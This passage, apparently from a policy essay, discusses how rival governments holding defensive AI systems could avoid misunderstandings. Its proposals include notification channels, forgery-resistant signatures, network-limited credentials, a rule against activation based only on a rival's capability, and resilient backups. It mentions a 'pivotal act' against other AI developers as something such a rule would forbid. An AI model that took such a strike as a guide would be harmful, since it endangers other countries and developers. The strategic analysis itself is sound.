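Notifying rivals of an activation, perhaps through the channel the United States and China have agreed to set up, could prevent some misunderstandings. But if the rival was the attacker, the message would help it escape or adapt. To reduce that risk, the government could give notice only after the first defensive steps, or leave out technical details. Rivals would be more likely to believe a notice if governments also used the channel for minor incidents, since a message sent only in the worst crisis might look like a trick.

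Schelling thought one side could benefit from paying for the other to have better warning. He compared rivals to distrustful business partners who each want a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford his, the other should buy it, because otherwise they can't do business. A government could likewise help a rival recognise its defensive AI, for example by giving the system an identifying signature that the rival's analysts could check. The signature would need some protection against forgery, since an attacker might copy it. The government would also have to accept that its system could no longer surprise the rival.

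Limiting activation to defence would reassure rivals for longer if they could verify the limit. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", weapons that would fire only in response to aggression. They think it would be hard to build a machine that reliably recognises aggression, because its owner would want to trick it into striking first and an enemy would want to trick it into staying switched off. A limit on location is easier, because the weapon only has to detect its location. For an AI system, the equivalent would be credentials that worked only on the networks it was defending. These could prevent an accidental attack on another country even if the rival did not trust them, but they would not prove that the owner had no unrestricted copy.

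A rule against activating the system solely because of a rival's capability would address the fear more directly. The key holders could activate it after a hostile act, but not because another country had finished a similar system or might be about to use it. Each government would then have less reason to fear that its own preparations would provoke the other. The rule would also forbid a pivotal act against developers who had attacked nobody. Officials could still evade it by exaggerating a minor intrusion, so someone independent would have to confirm that the hostile act had happened and was serious enough to justify activation.

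These remedies are easier to arrange between two governments than among many holders. Schelling noted that two sides have less reason to lower their guard if they also fear a third. But he thought any two could still gain from being slower to shoot at each other, like two armed watchmen patrolling the same dark building who might mistake each other for burglars.

Even a well-designed rule might fail if a government believed that waiting would be fatal. The country's defences therefore matter as much as the reserve's procedures, because they determine how much harm a late activation would do. During the Cold War, the United States spread out and protected its missiles so that it would not have to launch them at the first warning. Repairs to known software flaws, separate networks and tested backups could likewise let a government wait before responding to a suspected AI attack. If a hospital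 can work on paper for two days and restore its records from a copy the intruder cannot reach, the government has two more days to find out whether there has been an attack.
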